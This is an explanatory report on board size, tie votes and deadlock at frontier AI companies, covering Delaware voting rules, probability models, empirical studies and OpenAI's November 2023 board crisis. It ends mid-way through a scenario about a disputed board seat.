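# Board size and composition at frontier AI companies: ties, deadlock and how boards can be built

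## How a board votes, and what an even number changes

A company's board of directors has final authority over how the company is run, and it acts by vote. Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Two of them, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), have small boards. On a small board, a single vote can decide whether a chief executive keeps the job. A board with an even number of directors can also split equally, and a tied motion fails. How much trouble a tie causes depends on who the directors are, who chose them and what happens when one of them leaves.

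### What a board does and who can replace it

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, their boards manage the company's business or direct the people who do. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) says a start-up board's work includes hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay and budgets, and advising on long-term choices such as a sale of the company. Founders and investors bargain so hard over seats because the board decides who is chief executive. *The Evolution of the Board of Directors in Start-Ups and Emerging Companies* (Ryan and Consunji, 2025) advises founders to treat each change in the board's balance as a change in their own say and long-term role.

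In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director or the whole board without giving a reason. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause to remove them, and if one class of shares elects a particular director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Between elections, the remaining directors can usually fill an empty seat under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*.

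A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its shareholders elect and remove directors as they would in an ordinary corporation, because the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* keeps the ordinary rules except where it sets different ones. The directors' duties differ, because they must balance the shareholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The affected people have no vote and no right to sue. Only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

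A nonprofit without shares has members instead, and by default the members elect the board. Many nonprofits have no separate membership. For them, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* treats whoever has the right to elect the board as the members. The bylaws, a corporation's internal rules, can give that right to the sitting directors, who then choose their own successors. If such a board has an even number of directors and splits evenly, there are no shareholders to end the split by replacing directors. The directors have to resolve the split themselves, and a vote to add a tie-breaking director can also end in a tie.

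### The Delaware voting rule

Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code, a board can pass a motion at a meeting only if a quorum is present and a majority of the directors present vote for it. By default, a quorum is a majority of the total number of directors. A director who joins by telephone counts as present. An absent director cannot send a substitute, according to the web guide *Directors Cannot Vote By Proxy at Board Meetings*. The guide gives the example of a seven-member board, where four directors make a quorum and, if only those four attend, three of them can pass an ordinary motion.

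A board can also act without a meeting, but only if every director consents in writing or electronically, so one dissenter is enough to force a meeting. *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, explains that the law is this strict because each director has a right to hear the others and to try to persuade them. A court can also undo what some directors decide at a meeting if the rest had no notice of it.

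Bylaws can change many of these numbers. They can raise the quorum and, unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding document a company files with the state) provides otherwise, lower it to as little as one-third of the seats. They can require a supermajority, a share of the votes larger than a simple majority, but they cannot let a minority of those present carry a motion. Only the certificate can give directors unequal voting power, which would seem to include a casting vote, an extra vote that the chair uses only to break a tie. Nonprofits without shares have more freedom, since their certificates can set a quorum below one-third and arrange management in some other way. The votes a board needs to act therefore depend on the company's own documents as well as its number of seats.

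The table below shows how many directors it takes to pass or block a motion under the default rule, with every seat filled and every director present. A director who abstains counts as blocking. The last column instead gives the fewest votes that can pass a motion when only a quorum attends.

| Directors | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Share needed to pass | Votes to pass at a bare quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
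| 5 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 67% | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 57% | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 63% | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 60% | 4 |

A board of five needs three votes to act, while a board of six or seven needs four. Blocking a motion takes three votes on a board of five or six, and four on a board of seven. For example, three directors on a board of five can dismiss the chief executive. If a sixth director joins and sides with the chief executive, the three no longer have a majority. A seventh director who sides with them would restore it.

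On a board of six, the simple-majority rule is in effect a two-thirds rule, because a majority takes four votes. The share needed falls as even-numbered boards grow. A board of ten needs 60 percent, the same as a board of five.

An even number of directors benefits whoever prefers the status quo, and who that is depends on the motion. A tie on dismissing the chief executive keeps the chief executive in office, but a tie on the chief executive's budget leaves the company without an approved budget.

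### Ties and deadlocks

A tie is the result of one vote, while a deadlock is a lasting inability to decide something that the board needs to decide. Section 226 of the Delaware Code, which lets a court put an outside custodian in charge of a company, covers something close to a deadlock. It applies if the directors are so divided, equally or not, that they cannot reach the required vote, if the division is causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business, and if the shareholders cannot end it.

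Many ties never become deadlocks. Directors who split three to three over one candidate for chief executive may agree on another the next week. A deadlock can also arise without a tie, as when a seven-member board needs five votes for a decision and stays divided four to three for a year. Absences can cause a deadlock too. Boards of six and seven both need four directors for a quorum, so three absentees can stop all business on a board of six but not on a full board of seven.

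Start-ups often guard against ties with an independent director. Ryan and Consunji describe the seat as "a sort of tiebreaker" where founders and investors would otherwise hold equal numbers of seats. They use "independent" to mean that the director has no affiliation with the company or any of its investors. A looser, common definition requires only that the director is not an employee and has no material tie to the company, so some investors' nominees may meet it.

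Delaware's conflict rules use another concept, the "disinterested director", and apply it one transaction at a time. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a director is disinterested if they are not a party to the transaction, have no material interest in it and have no material relationship with anyone who does. Being nominated by an interested person does not by itself disqualify a director. At a listed company, if the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, there is a strong presumption that the director is disinterested. A venture capitalist on the board may therefore be disinterested in a vote on the chief executive's pay and still fail Ryan and Consunji's test. None of these definitions can be used to predict how a director will vote. A bloc, meaning a group of directors likely to vote together on the matter in dispute, can include people who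 formally qualify as independent.

### Vacancies and recusals

An odd number of seats is no guarantee of an odd number of voters. The default quorum depends on the "total number of directors", and as Laster explains, Delaware courts read that phrase to mean seats, whether or not anyone occupies them. Take a board with seven seats, and so a quorum of four:

- With one vacancy, six directors can vote. Four votes pass a motion and three block it, exactly as on a board of six.
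- With two vacancies, five can vote and three votes pass a motion.
- With three vacancies, all four remaining directors must attend to make a quorum, so any one of them can halt business by staying away.
- With four vacancies, the three who remain can do nothing as a board except fill the empty seats.

The rule is different in the District of Columbia, where the D.C. Code's *Quorum and voting* section sets the default quorum at a majority of the directors in office before the meeting begins. If only three of seven directors remained, the board could still act, and two of them would make a quorum.

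Vacancies at Applied Energetics, a small defence-technology company, left its board first deadlocked and then with a single director. The board had three seats, but from March 2015 it had only two directors, George Farley and John Levy. They disagreed about whether to revive the business, and neither could outvote the other. Levy resigned in early 2016. Farley then issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Laster held that one director on a three-seat board had no authority to do either, although a court might still validate the acts afterwards. Farley could lawfully have appointed new directors by himself, but he had asked at least six people and all of them declined.

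In a second Delaware case, resignations shifted the board majority from one side to the other. *Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P. v. Bäcker* (Slights, 2020) describes the struggle over QLess, which makes queue-management software. Its founder, Alex Bäcker, controlled two of the five board seats, two investment firms controlled one each, and an independent director held the fifth. In March 2019 a majority of the board concluded that Bäcker should no longer be chief executive. That majority included a director Bäcker had appointed, so Bäcker replaced him with his own father, and his opponents lost their majority. They regained it in June, after an outside investigation substantiated many of the staff's complaints about Bäcker.

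That autumn one investment firm's director resigned. The firm had the sole right to fill the seat, but its candidate never took it because the company's lawyer wrongly advised that the board had to vote on him. On 14 November the independent director also resigned. At a telephone meeting the next day, Bäcker announced that he and his father now outnumbered the one remaining investor director. The two men dismissed the new chief executive, reinstated Bäcker and set the quorum for a six-member board at three, which would have let Bäcker's side meet alone.

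Slights voided all of it. The Bäckers had led the others to attend in the belief that the new chief executive would receive the board seat that went with his job. That would have given the board an even number of members, four, and protected him, because the Bäckers' two votes would not have been a majority. But two resignations had cut the board from five directors to three in under two months without anyone redesigning it, and the power to appoint and replace particular directors affected the outcome more than the number of seats did.

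When a director withdraws from a decision because of a conflict of interest, known as recusal, the effect on the vote can depend on whether they stay in the room. Section 144 of the Delaware Code allows directors with a conflict to count towards the quorum, and section 141 requires a majority of the directors present, with no exception for those who abstain. On a literal reading, a recused director who stays has the same effect as a vote against. Whether the director stays or leaves matters most on a board with an even number of members. On a board of six, four of the other five directors must agree if the recused director stays, but only three if that director leaves. On a board of seven, four of the other six must agree in either case.

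Votes are counted differently when directors want to protect a deal from later lawsuits over a conflict of interest. One route under section 144 requires approval by a majority of the disinterested directors in office, even if they are too few for a quorum. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. Boards can also send other disputes to a committee with an odd number of members, though a divided board would first have to agree on who sits on it.

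### Why an AI company's board may split more sharply

Directors of an ordinary company share one legal goal, the long-term value of the company to its shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that goal. They can still disagree sharply about how to reach it. Directors of a company with a safety mission as well as commercial aims can also disagree about the goal itself. In a public benefit corporation, directors must balance three interests, and the Delaware Code assigns no weights to them.

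Courts are unlikely to tell directors how much weight to give each interest. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a July 2026 decision about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation whose lenders raised their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent in a rescue financing. The Court of Chancery held that the directors did not have to pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the other interests, as directors of an ordinary company would in a sale of control. It dismissed the shareholders' claims because the law protects a balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Two directors of an AI company could therefore weigh safety against revenue in good faith, reach opposite answers and both be within the law, so the law would not help a divided board choose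 between them.

Such a disagreement is harder to contain on a small board that includes founders. Ryan and Consunji note that it is not uncommon for every director of a young company to also be an officer or employee, so the directors supervise themselves. A chief executive who holds one of six seats and attends the vote on their own dismissal can be removed only if four of the other five directors agree. With so few seats, one resignation can also create or destroy a majority.

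The argument that mission divides AI boards is stronger than the evidence for it. Fan and Nguyen cite a press report in which one source attributed the friction on OpenAI's six-member board in November 2023 to a clash between commercialization and the nonprofit mission. QLess had no safety mission, and its directors still split in a familiar way, between the founder and his investors. An AI company can have that conflict as well as one over mission.

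## What models and measurements say about ties, size and expertise

Voting rules determine only what happens after a tie. Probability gives a baseline for estimating how often ties occur and whether a board that can tie makes worse decisions.

### How often an even-numbered board ties

If each director decides independently and is equally likely to vote for or against a motion, a board of two has a 50 percent chance of a tie, because two of the four possible voting patterns are ties. On a larger even-sized board, the number of tied patterns is the number of ways to pick half of the directors. For six directors, that is 20 of the 64 possible patterns, or about 31 percent.

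| Directors | Tied patterns | All patterns | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 20 | 64 | 31.3% |
| 8 | 70 | 256 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 252 | 1,024 | 24.6% |

Adding directors in pairs reduces the chance of a tie slowly, and a board has to grow to roughly four times its size to halve that chance. How likely the directors are to support the motion matters much more. With six directors, the chance of a tie is 18.5 percent if each is 70 percent likely to support the motion, and 1.5 percent if each is 90 percent likely to.

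Blocs matter even more. The next table compares six-member boards with different make-ups, assuming that two blocs vote against each other and that any uncommitted directors vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way.

| Make-up of a six-member board | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|
| Six uncommitted directors | 31.3% |
| Blocs of four and two | 0% |
| Blocs of three and one, two uncommitted | 25% |
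| Blocs of two and two, two uncommitted | 50% |
| Blocs of three and two, one uncommitted | 50% |
| Blocs of three and three | 100% |

Boards with the same six seats can have any chance of a tie from zero to 100%. Ties also affect the blocs unequally. When three directors face two and one is uncommitted, a motion from the bloc of three passes half the time and ties half the time, while a motion from the bloc of two can tie but cannot pass.

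A seventh, uncommitted director would end the ties between two blocs of three but would also decide every disputed vote, so the blocs would have good reason to fight over who fills that seat.

### Whether an even-numbered board decides worse

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed in his jury theorem that if people vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is right more often than any one member. The majority's accuracy rises as the group grows from one odd number to the next.

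If each director on a board of five is independently right 70 percent of the time, exactly three are right 30.9 percent of the time, exactly four 36.0 percent and all five 16.8 percent. The majority is right 83.7 percent of the time. With a sixth equally accurate director and a coin flip to break ties, the board would still be right 83.7 percent of the time.

The sixth vote can change the result only when the other five split three to two. In 9.3 percent of all votes, three of the five are right and the sixth director is wrong, which turns a correct decision into a tie. In another 9.3 percent, three of the five are wrong and the sixth is right, which turns a mistake into a tie. The coin settles half the ties in each group correctly, so the gains and losses cancel.

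Under the usual rule that ties fail, a board of six behaves differently from a board of five:

| Board and rule | Good motions passed | Bad motions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Five directors, three votes needed | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Six directors, a coin breaks ties | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Six directors, ties fail | 74.4% | 7.0% |
| Seven directors, four votes needed | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| Seven directors, five votes needed | 64.7% | 2.9% |

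The best argument for an even-numbered board is that it acts less often and makes a smaller share of mistakes when it does. If half of proposals are good, a board of six passes about 41 percent of all proposals, and 91 percent of those it passes are good. A board of five passes half of all proposals, and 84 percent of those are good.

Adding a sixth director to a board of five lowers the share of bad motions that pass by 9.3 percentage points, but it lowers the share of good ones by the same amount. If good and bad motions are equally common, the board of six does better only when passing a bad motion does more harm than failing to pass a good one. If managers screen motions so that 80 percent are good, passing a bad one has to do more than four times as much harm as failing to pass a good one.

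Making motions harder to pass does not always make the company safer, because a tied vote on stopping a dangerous project lets it continue. A supermajority rule is more precise than an even-sized board, because the board can require it only for some decisions. Seven directors who need five votes pass fewer bad motions than six who need four, but they also reject more good ones.

These figures assume that directors make mistakes independently, but real directors often read the same papers and rely on the same chief executive for information. If they all follow one briefing that is right 70 percent of the time, the board is right 70 percent of the time at any size. The figures also assume that directors share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it.

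### How a board can deadlock without a tie

*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) models a board of three or more directors who want different things and decide by strict majority. Whether the number of directors is odd or even, the board may keep a policy that every director thinks is worse than the available alternative, which the paper calls deadlock.

The board votes twice, each time choosing between the policy in place, which could be a chief executive, and one alternative. Every policy has a quality between 0 and 1 that all directors value equally. It also has a type, and a director whose favourite type is in place gets an extra benefit. That benefit could be a private gain or reflect an honest belief, for example that an outsider would run the company better. The board is "aligned" if a majority of directors share a favourite type and "diverse" otherwise.

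The model is easiest to follow starting from the second and final vote. Directors then have no later decision to protect, and on a diverse board no type has majority support. The deciding vote therefore belongs to a director who considers only quality, and the better policy wins.

At the first vote, directors can see this coming. A director's favourite type may become available at the second vote, but it will win only if it is better than whatever is then in place. Choosing a good policy now makes that less likely, while keeping a bad one leaves more room for the favourite later. Suppose that neither policy on offer today is any director's favourite type. Every director then votes to keep the worse one if

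p × b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Here p is the chance that the director's favourite type becomes available at the second vote, b is the extra benefit from it, and δ is the weight the director gives the later period relative to the present. The current policy has quality v₀, and the better alternative has quality v₁.

For example, suppose the current chief executive has a quality of 0.2, the alternative has a quality of 0.4, and p is one in four. The directors keep the worse chief executive once b reaches 2.2 if the later period counts four times as much as the present, or 5.2 if the two periods count equally. Directors who expect to leave soon care less about later votes, which in this model is a reason for shorter terms.

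Even the lower figure describes a very strong preference, since a benefit of 2.2 is more than twice the difference between the worst possible chief executive and the best. In this model, mild differences of opinion produce deadlock only if directors care far more about the future than about the present. When deadlock occurs in the example, directors vote unanimously to keep the worse chief executive, so a record of the votes would show no division.

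Diversity can make deadlock worse because opposing biases do not cancel out. *Deadlock on the Board* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the example of an activist investor's representative who favours selling parts of the company. Adding executives who favour investment does not balance the board, because they block even good candidates who would sell, to protect their own chances later.

An aligned board avoids this because its majority knows it will also win the next vote, but that majority imposes its preferences on everyone else. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that shareholders do better with a diverse board when biases are small and with an aligned board when they are large. By diversity they mean differences in aims or beliefs. They acknowledge that directors with varied experience may also bring better information and ideas, which the model leaves out.

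The same incentives can make a board act too readily. Directors may replace a good policy with a worse one because the worse one will be easier to replace later. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that this may be why some boards dismiss a chief executive before finding a successor. With a weak interim chief executive, or none at all, every faction can still hope to get the successor it wants.

Their main example is the ride-hailing company Uber, which spent several months of 2017 without a chief executive while its eight directors looked for one. They quote press reports, including a claim that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, wanted a weak successor so that he could return. Some directors opposed one candidate, Meg Whitman, because of her ties to Benchmark, an investor with a board seat. Whitman withdrew, saying the board was "still too fractured". Uber's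 board had an even number of members, but these reports describe factions rather than a tied vote. Factions can also stall the choice of new directors, as at OpenAI in 2023.

#### Why a chief executive may gain from a divided board

A divided board struggles to agree on a new chief executive, which protects the current one. In an early version of *Deadlock on the Board*, Donaldson, Piacentino and Malenko argued that a chief executive may therefore appoint unbiased directors, or even directors biased against him, to create deadlock. In their 2018 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they wrote that deadlock can serve a chief executive better than "buddies on the board".

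The published version puts more weight on a benefit of letting insiders influence appointments: directors who expect to win future votes have less reason to block a good candidate now. For example, suppose three directors have different favourites and two more directors will soon join. If one of the three can choose both newcomers, that director will lead a majority of three out of five. Donaldson and colleagues find that, under some conditions, shareholders gain by giving sitting directors just enough say over appointments to prevent deadlock. Giving them complete control would let their own preferences dominate the board, which is a risk for nonprofits whose directors elect their successors.

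The policy advice is less settled than the mathematics. The 2018 summary warns against too much diversity, long tenures and staggered elections. ECGI's *Deadlock on the Board*, another summary of the same work, repeats the first two warnings but, in place of the third, advises against giving shareholders full control over director elections. In an extension in the published paper, a board that mixes long-serving and short-serving directors can outperform a board with only one kind.

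Directors in the model also cannot strike bargains. Real directors can agree to appoint one side's choice of chief executive and the other side's choice of chair, which might end a deadlock that the model predicts would continue.

Evidence for the model is indirect, because boards rarely publish their votes. Donaldson and colleagues cite studies in which companies with more diverse boards changed their policies less often and made fewer strategic changes, such as selling divisions. They accept that there could be other explanations, including directors blocking proposals out of spite. A better test would check whether diversity slows a board down most when its directors expect to stay long.

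### Companies with even-numbered boards

The most detailed evidence on even-numbered boards comes from China. *Agency Problems in Firms with an Even Number of Directors* (He and Luo, 2018) uses 13,752 annual observations of listed companies from 2004 to 2013. In about 17.7 percent of them, the board had an even number of directors, and in 51.3 percent it had exactly nine.

He and Luo looked mainly for signs that controlling shareholders were taking money out of the company at other shareholders' expense. One sign was lending to related companies, since borrowers often paid no interest or never repaid the loan. After controlling for company size, profitability, ownership, board size and other factors, they found that:

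- lending of this kind was about 14 percent higher at companies with even-numbered boards, relative to the average for companies with odd-numbered boards;
- the odds that some director missed a meeting during the year were about 32 percent higher;
- even-numbered boards held slightly fewer meetings, a difference of about 1.7 percent;
- the stock-market value of companies with even-numbered boards was about 7.7 percent lower.

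Auditors were also more likely to qualify their opinion of these companies' accounts, and regulators more often penalised the companies for accounting irregularities.

He and Luo do not claim that even numbers caused any of this. They argue that controlling shareholders who expect no opposition don't need to guard against ties, so an even number may be a sign that they already control the board. He and Luo also oppose banning even-numbered boards, because adding or removing one director would leave the controlling shareholder in charge.

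The voting record supports their caution. In the Chinese research they cite, dissenting votes made up less than 1 percent of the total, and boards never rejected a controlling shareholder's proposal. If each director dissented independently 1 percent of the time, a board of eight, the most common even size in the sample, would tie about once in 1.5 million votes. Dissent probably clusters around disputed matters, which would make ties more common, but they still could not plausibly explain a 14 percent difference in lending.

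Another possibility is that many even-numbered boards are odd-numbered boards that have lost a director, perhaps because the company is in trouble. He and Luo partly tested this by comparing companies whose boards were always even-numbered with those whose boards were always odd-numbered, and their results changed little. They also matched companies with similar characteristics and followed companies that switched between odd and even. Most of the differences remained, but the link with accounting irregularities disappeared among the companies that switched.

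American studies reach similar conclusions, with more emphasis on voting. In *Three essays on corporate finance*, Deng (2012) proposed a model in which odd-numbered boards combine directors' information more efficiently, and found that companies with such boards performed better. Related work by Deng, Gao and Liu (2012) found that American companies with even-numbered boards had weaker operating performance and a lower Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the recorded value of its assets.

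Gao and Huang's *The Even-Odd Nature of Audit Committees and Corporate Earnings Quality* (2016) examines audit committees, the board committees that oversee company accounts. Companies whose audit committees had an odd number of members were less likely to have to correct published accounts. The difference was larger when committees were small and when members' opinions varied more, which is when ties should be most common. This pattern is more consistent with a real effect of ties than the Chinese results are. But the difference was also larger where managers were more entrenched, which fits He and Luo's view that even numbers are a sign of weak oversight.

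### Size, independence and expertise

Early studies linked smaller boards to better company performance, though later work complicated that result. Yermack (1996), in *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors*, studied 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991 and found a higher Tobin's Q at those with smaller boards. *Exit, Voice, and the Role of Corporate Directors* covers 82 companies that attempted 106 acquisitions in the 1980s, and those with smaller boards also did better.

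Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?*, found that the relationship between board size and company value depends on how much advice a company needs. Larger boards were associated with lower value at simpler companies, but with higher value at companies that were large, diversified or heavily indebted. An AI developer that spends billions of dollars and pursues many lines of research may resemble the companies that need more advice. The study also found some evidence that research-intensive companies were worth more when insiders held a larger share of the seats, which counts against filling such a board entirely with outsiders.

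Studies of board independence have mostly found little effect on average performance. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, found that large American companies with more independent boards did not go on to perform better. Companies with low profits tended to add independent directors, so a simple comparison could make those directors look harmful even if they did no harm.

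Terjesen, Couto and Francisco (2015), in *Does the presence of independent and female directors impact firm performance*, examined 3,876 listed companies in 47 countries. Independent directors did not contribute to performance unless the board also included women. They may still be useful, since a director who matters only in a rare crisis would barely affect average returns. But the result suggests that the formal label "independent" is a poor guide to how a director behaves. He and Luo note that large shareholders in China nominated 70 percent of the independent directors who were supposed to monitor them.

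Independent directors may also resign rather than challenge poor management. *Exit, Voice, and the Role of Corporate Directors* found that outside directors often did this, and that having more of them did not improve results. Resignations can also shift a board's majority, as happened at QLess.

Expertise has mixed effects. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied American banks around the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed only slightly better before the crisis, then performed worse during it. The researchers attribute this to the experts supporting risks that looked worthwhile for shareholders at the time. The results did not appear to come from powerful chief executives choosing compliant experts.

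Technical experts on an AI company's board could likewise understand a risk well and still support taking it. Whether they did would depend on their goals as well as their knowledge. The banking study cannot show what they would do, because bank directors answered to shareholders, while many AI companies have a separate public mission.

Experience can also improve a board's advice more than its supervision. *Directors older and wiser or too old to govern* reports that companies with older independent directors had weaker oversight of acquisitions, executive pay and financial reporting. The older directors also attended fewer meetings, but those with specialised experience could give particularly valuable advice. A company that appoints an expert to improve its decisions may therefore need someone else to challenge the chief executive.

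### The limits of studies of listed companies

Companies choose their boards, and whatever led them to choose a particular board may also affect their performance, so comparisons between companies can mislead. Cremers, Litov and Sepe studied staggered boards, where only some directors face election each year. They found that companies with staggered boards had lower values than other companies. But when they followed the same companies over time, they found that adopting a staggered board was associated with a rise in value. Companies that were already worth less may have been more likely to adopt one.

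Boards deliberate in private, so researchers cannot see much of what they would need to study. Directors can settle a dispute before the meeting, drop a motion that would tie, or vote unanimously for a compromise that nobody likes. Donaldson and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 67 percent of directors reported that their boards had been unable to decide some issues, and 30 percent reported a dispute that threatened the company's survival. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary gives 37 percent for the second figure. On either figure, serious conflict appears far more common than dissenting votes. The survey does not separate even-numbered boards from odd-numbered ones, so it cannot show how many of these disputes began with a tie.

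The companies in these studies also differ from OpenAI and Anthropic because almost all were publicly traded. Most of the studies measured success by profits or market value. A board that delayed a profitable but dangerous AI model could score badly on both measures, even if the delay was the right decision.

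## OpenAI in 2023: nine directors become six, and four remove the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed his ally Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so the directors had no shareholders to answer to and chose new directors themselves. The board's three-to-three split, which some commentators blamed for the crisis, mattered less in the November vote than in the months before it.

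### How nine directors became six

Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed the membership from OpenAI's tax filings, archived web pages and the directors' online profiles. At the start of 2023 there were nine directors:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive;
- Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board;
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist;
- Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock;
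- Shivon Zilis, a former adviser to OpenAI;
- Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA agent;
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur;
- Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Hoffman left first, citing possible conflicts with his investments. His LinkedIn profile lists his departure as January, but the press did not report it until March. A reader commenting under Loeber's timeline claims, citing the news site Semafor, that Altman forced Hoffman out. Zilis resigned on 23 March without giving a public reason. Hurd resigned on 13 July to focus on his presidential campaign, which he abandoned three months later.

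The table shows how each departure changed the balance between the three executives and the outsiders, assuming that every director attends and a motion needs a simple majority.

| Stage | Executives | Outsiders | Votes to pass | Could the outsiders pass a motion alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023, nine directors | 3 | 6 | 5 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| After Hoffman left, eight directors | 3 | 5 | 5 | Yes, if all five agreed |
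| After Zilis left, seven directors | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes, if all four agreed |
| After Hurd left, six directors | 3 | 3 | 4 | No |

If "independent" means only that a director is not an employee, OpenAI's board lost its independent majority on 13 July. The executives did not gain a majority either, so each group then needed at least one vote from the other to form one.

Under a stricter definition of independence, the outside directors look less independent from the start. Zilis is the mother of some of Elon Musk's children, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026). Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Zilis as his ally inside the organisation. She answered "Certainly not" when they asked whether passing information to Musk had been part of her job as a director (California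 Insider, 2026).

Loeber also raises concerns about the three outsiders who remained. D'Angelo was building Poe, an AI chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI. Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-member advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Loeber argues that this made their votes on OpenAI's board predictable. But two votes were not enough to dismiss anyone, and neither D'Angelo nor OpenAI's chief scientist, who joined them in removing the chief executive in November, sat on the centre's advisory board.

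Loeber suggests that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. A seventh director could have changed the outcome by persuading one of the four to wait or by warning Altman, but not by vote alone, because four votes would still have been a majority of seven. Two more directors would have raised the majority to five, so the four could at most have tied.

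### Whether the board was deadlocked over new directors

The day after the dismissal, Loeber asked whether the three seats had stayed empty because the board was deadlocked over whom to appoint. A reader replied under the timeline that they had, citing New York Times and Wall Street Journal reports of a stalemate.

Hurd's resignation left the board split three to three. Much as in Donaldson and colleagues' model, each group had reason to reject the other's candidates to protect its position in later votes, and a vote on any of them would tie. The resignation of a director from the opposing group could therefore help either group more than a new appointment, because it would leave three votes against two.

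OpenAI took about two months to fill a board seat in 2018, when Musk left on 20 February and D'Angelo joined on 24 April. By 17 November 2023, three seats had been empty for longer than that: Hoffman's for about ten months, Zilis's for almost eight and Hurd's for four.

But the timing also counts against the argument. The board had seven members from 23 March to 13 July, and its four outsiders could have appointed a new director over the objections of all three executives, but did not do so in those sixteen weeks. The six-member board left the seats empty for about eighteen weeks, only slightly longer. An even number of directors can't explain the first delay. Perhaps the outsiders disagreed with one another, or did not want to impose a colleague on a chief executive whom most of them still supported.

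The lack of a known tied vote is weaker evidence against the claim, because directors who still hoped to settle matters privately would have had good reason to avoid a vote that would expose the two camps.

Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded, produced sworn evidence about this period. TechYes (2026) describes the unsealing of thousands of pages before the trial, including parts of 2025 depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and others. In his deposition on 1 October, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession, though he could not remember which ones. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’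 OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever also spoke at the trial of about a year of concern before the vote.

Sutskever was describing who sat on the board. He was not describing a failed vote on a candidate. The claims that make up the deadlock argument have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Sutskever waited for a board majority that was not clearly friendly to Altman | His sworn testimony |
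| Departures produced that majority | His sworn testimony, with dates from Loeber |
| The directors could not agree on replacements | Press reports of a stalemate |
| A three-to-three split kept the seats empty | Inference from the membership, and only for the period after 13 July |

The board failed for months to fill three seats, and the press reports make a deadlock the most likely explanation. There is less support for the claim that ties caused the deadlock. Sutskever's testimony also undermines the idea of two fixed camps, since he was one of the three executives and had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He may have sided with Altman on appointments and against him on whether he should stay chief executive, in which case the same six people could have split three to three on one motion and four to two on another.

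By mid-November the four directors who opposed Altman had enough votes to fill the empty seats. They could have added allies first and dismissed him later from a stronger position, but proposing new directors would have alerted him, which they were determined to avoid.

### From one disputed seat to a plan for dismissal

In October 2023 Toner published an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on safety, and Altman wanted her off the board. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's account that Altman misled other directors to get her removed. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that Altman accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in how he tried to remove her but denied trying to manipulate the board. Sutskever testified that he thought the paper was a strange thing for a director to write and "not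 far from obviously inappropriate". He supported removing Toner or asking her to leave, at least at one point.

Suppose that all three executives wanted Toner gone and the other two outsiders did not. Whether she could keep her seat would depend on how the board handled her conflict of interest:

- If all six directors voted, the result would be three to three and she would stay.
- If she remained in the room but abstained, three of the six directors present would support the motion, and it would still fail.
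- If she left the room, the motion would pass by three votes to two under a rule that counted only those present. It would fail if the rule required a majority of all six directors in office.
- If she resigned under pressure, there would be no vote. The executives would hold three of the five remaining seats and could choose the next directors.

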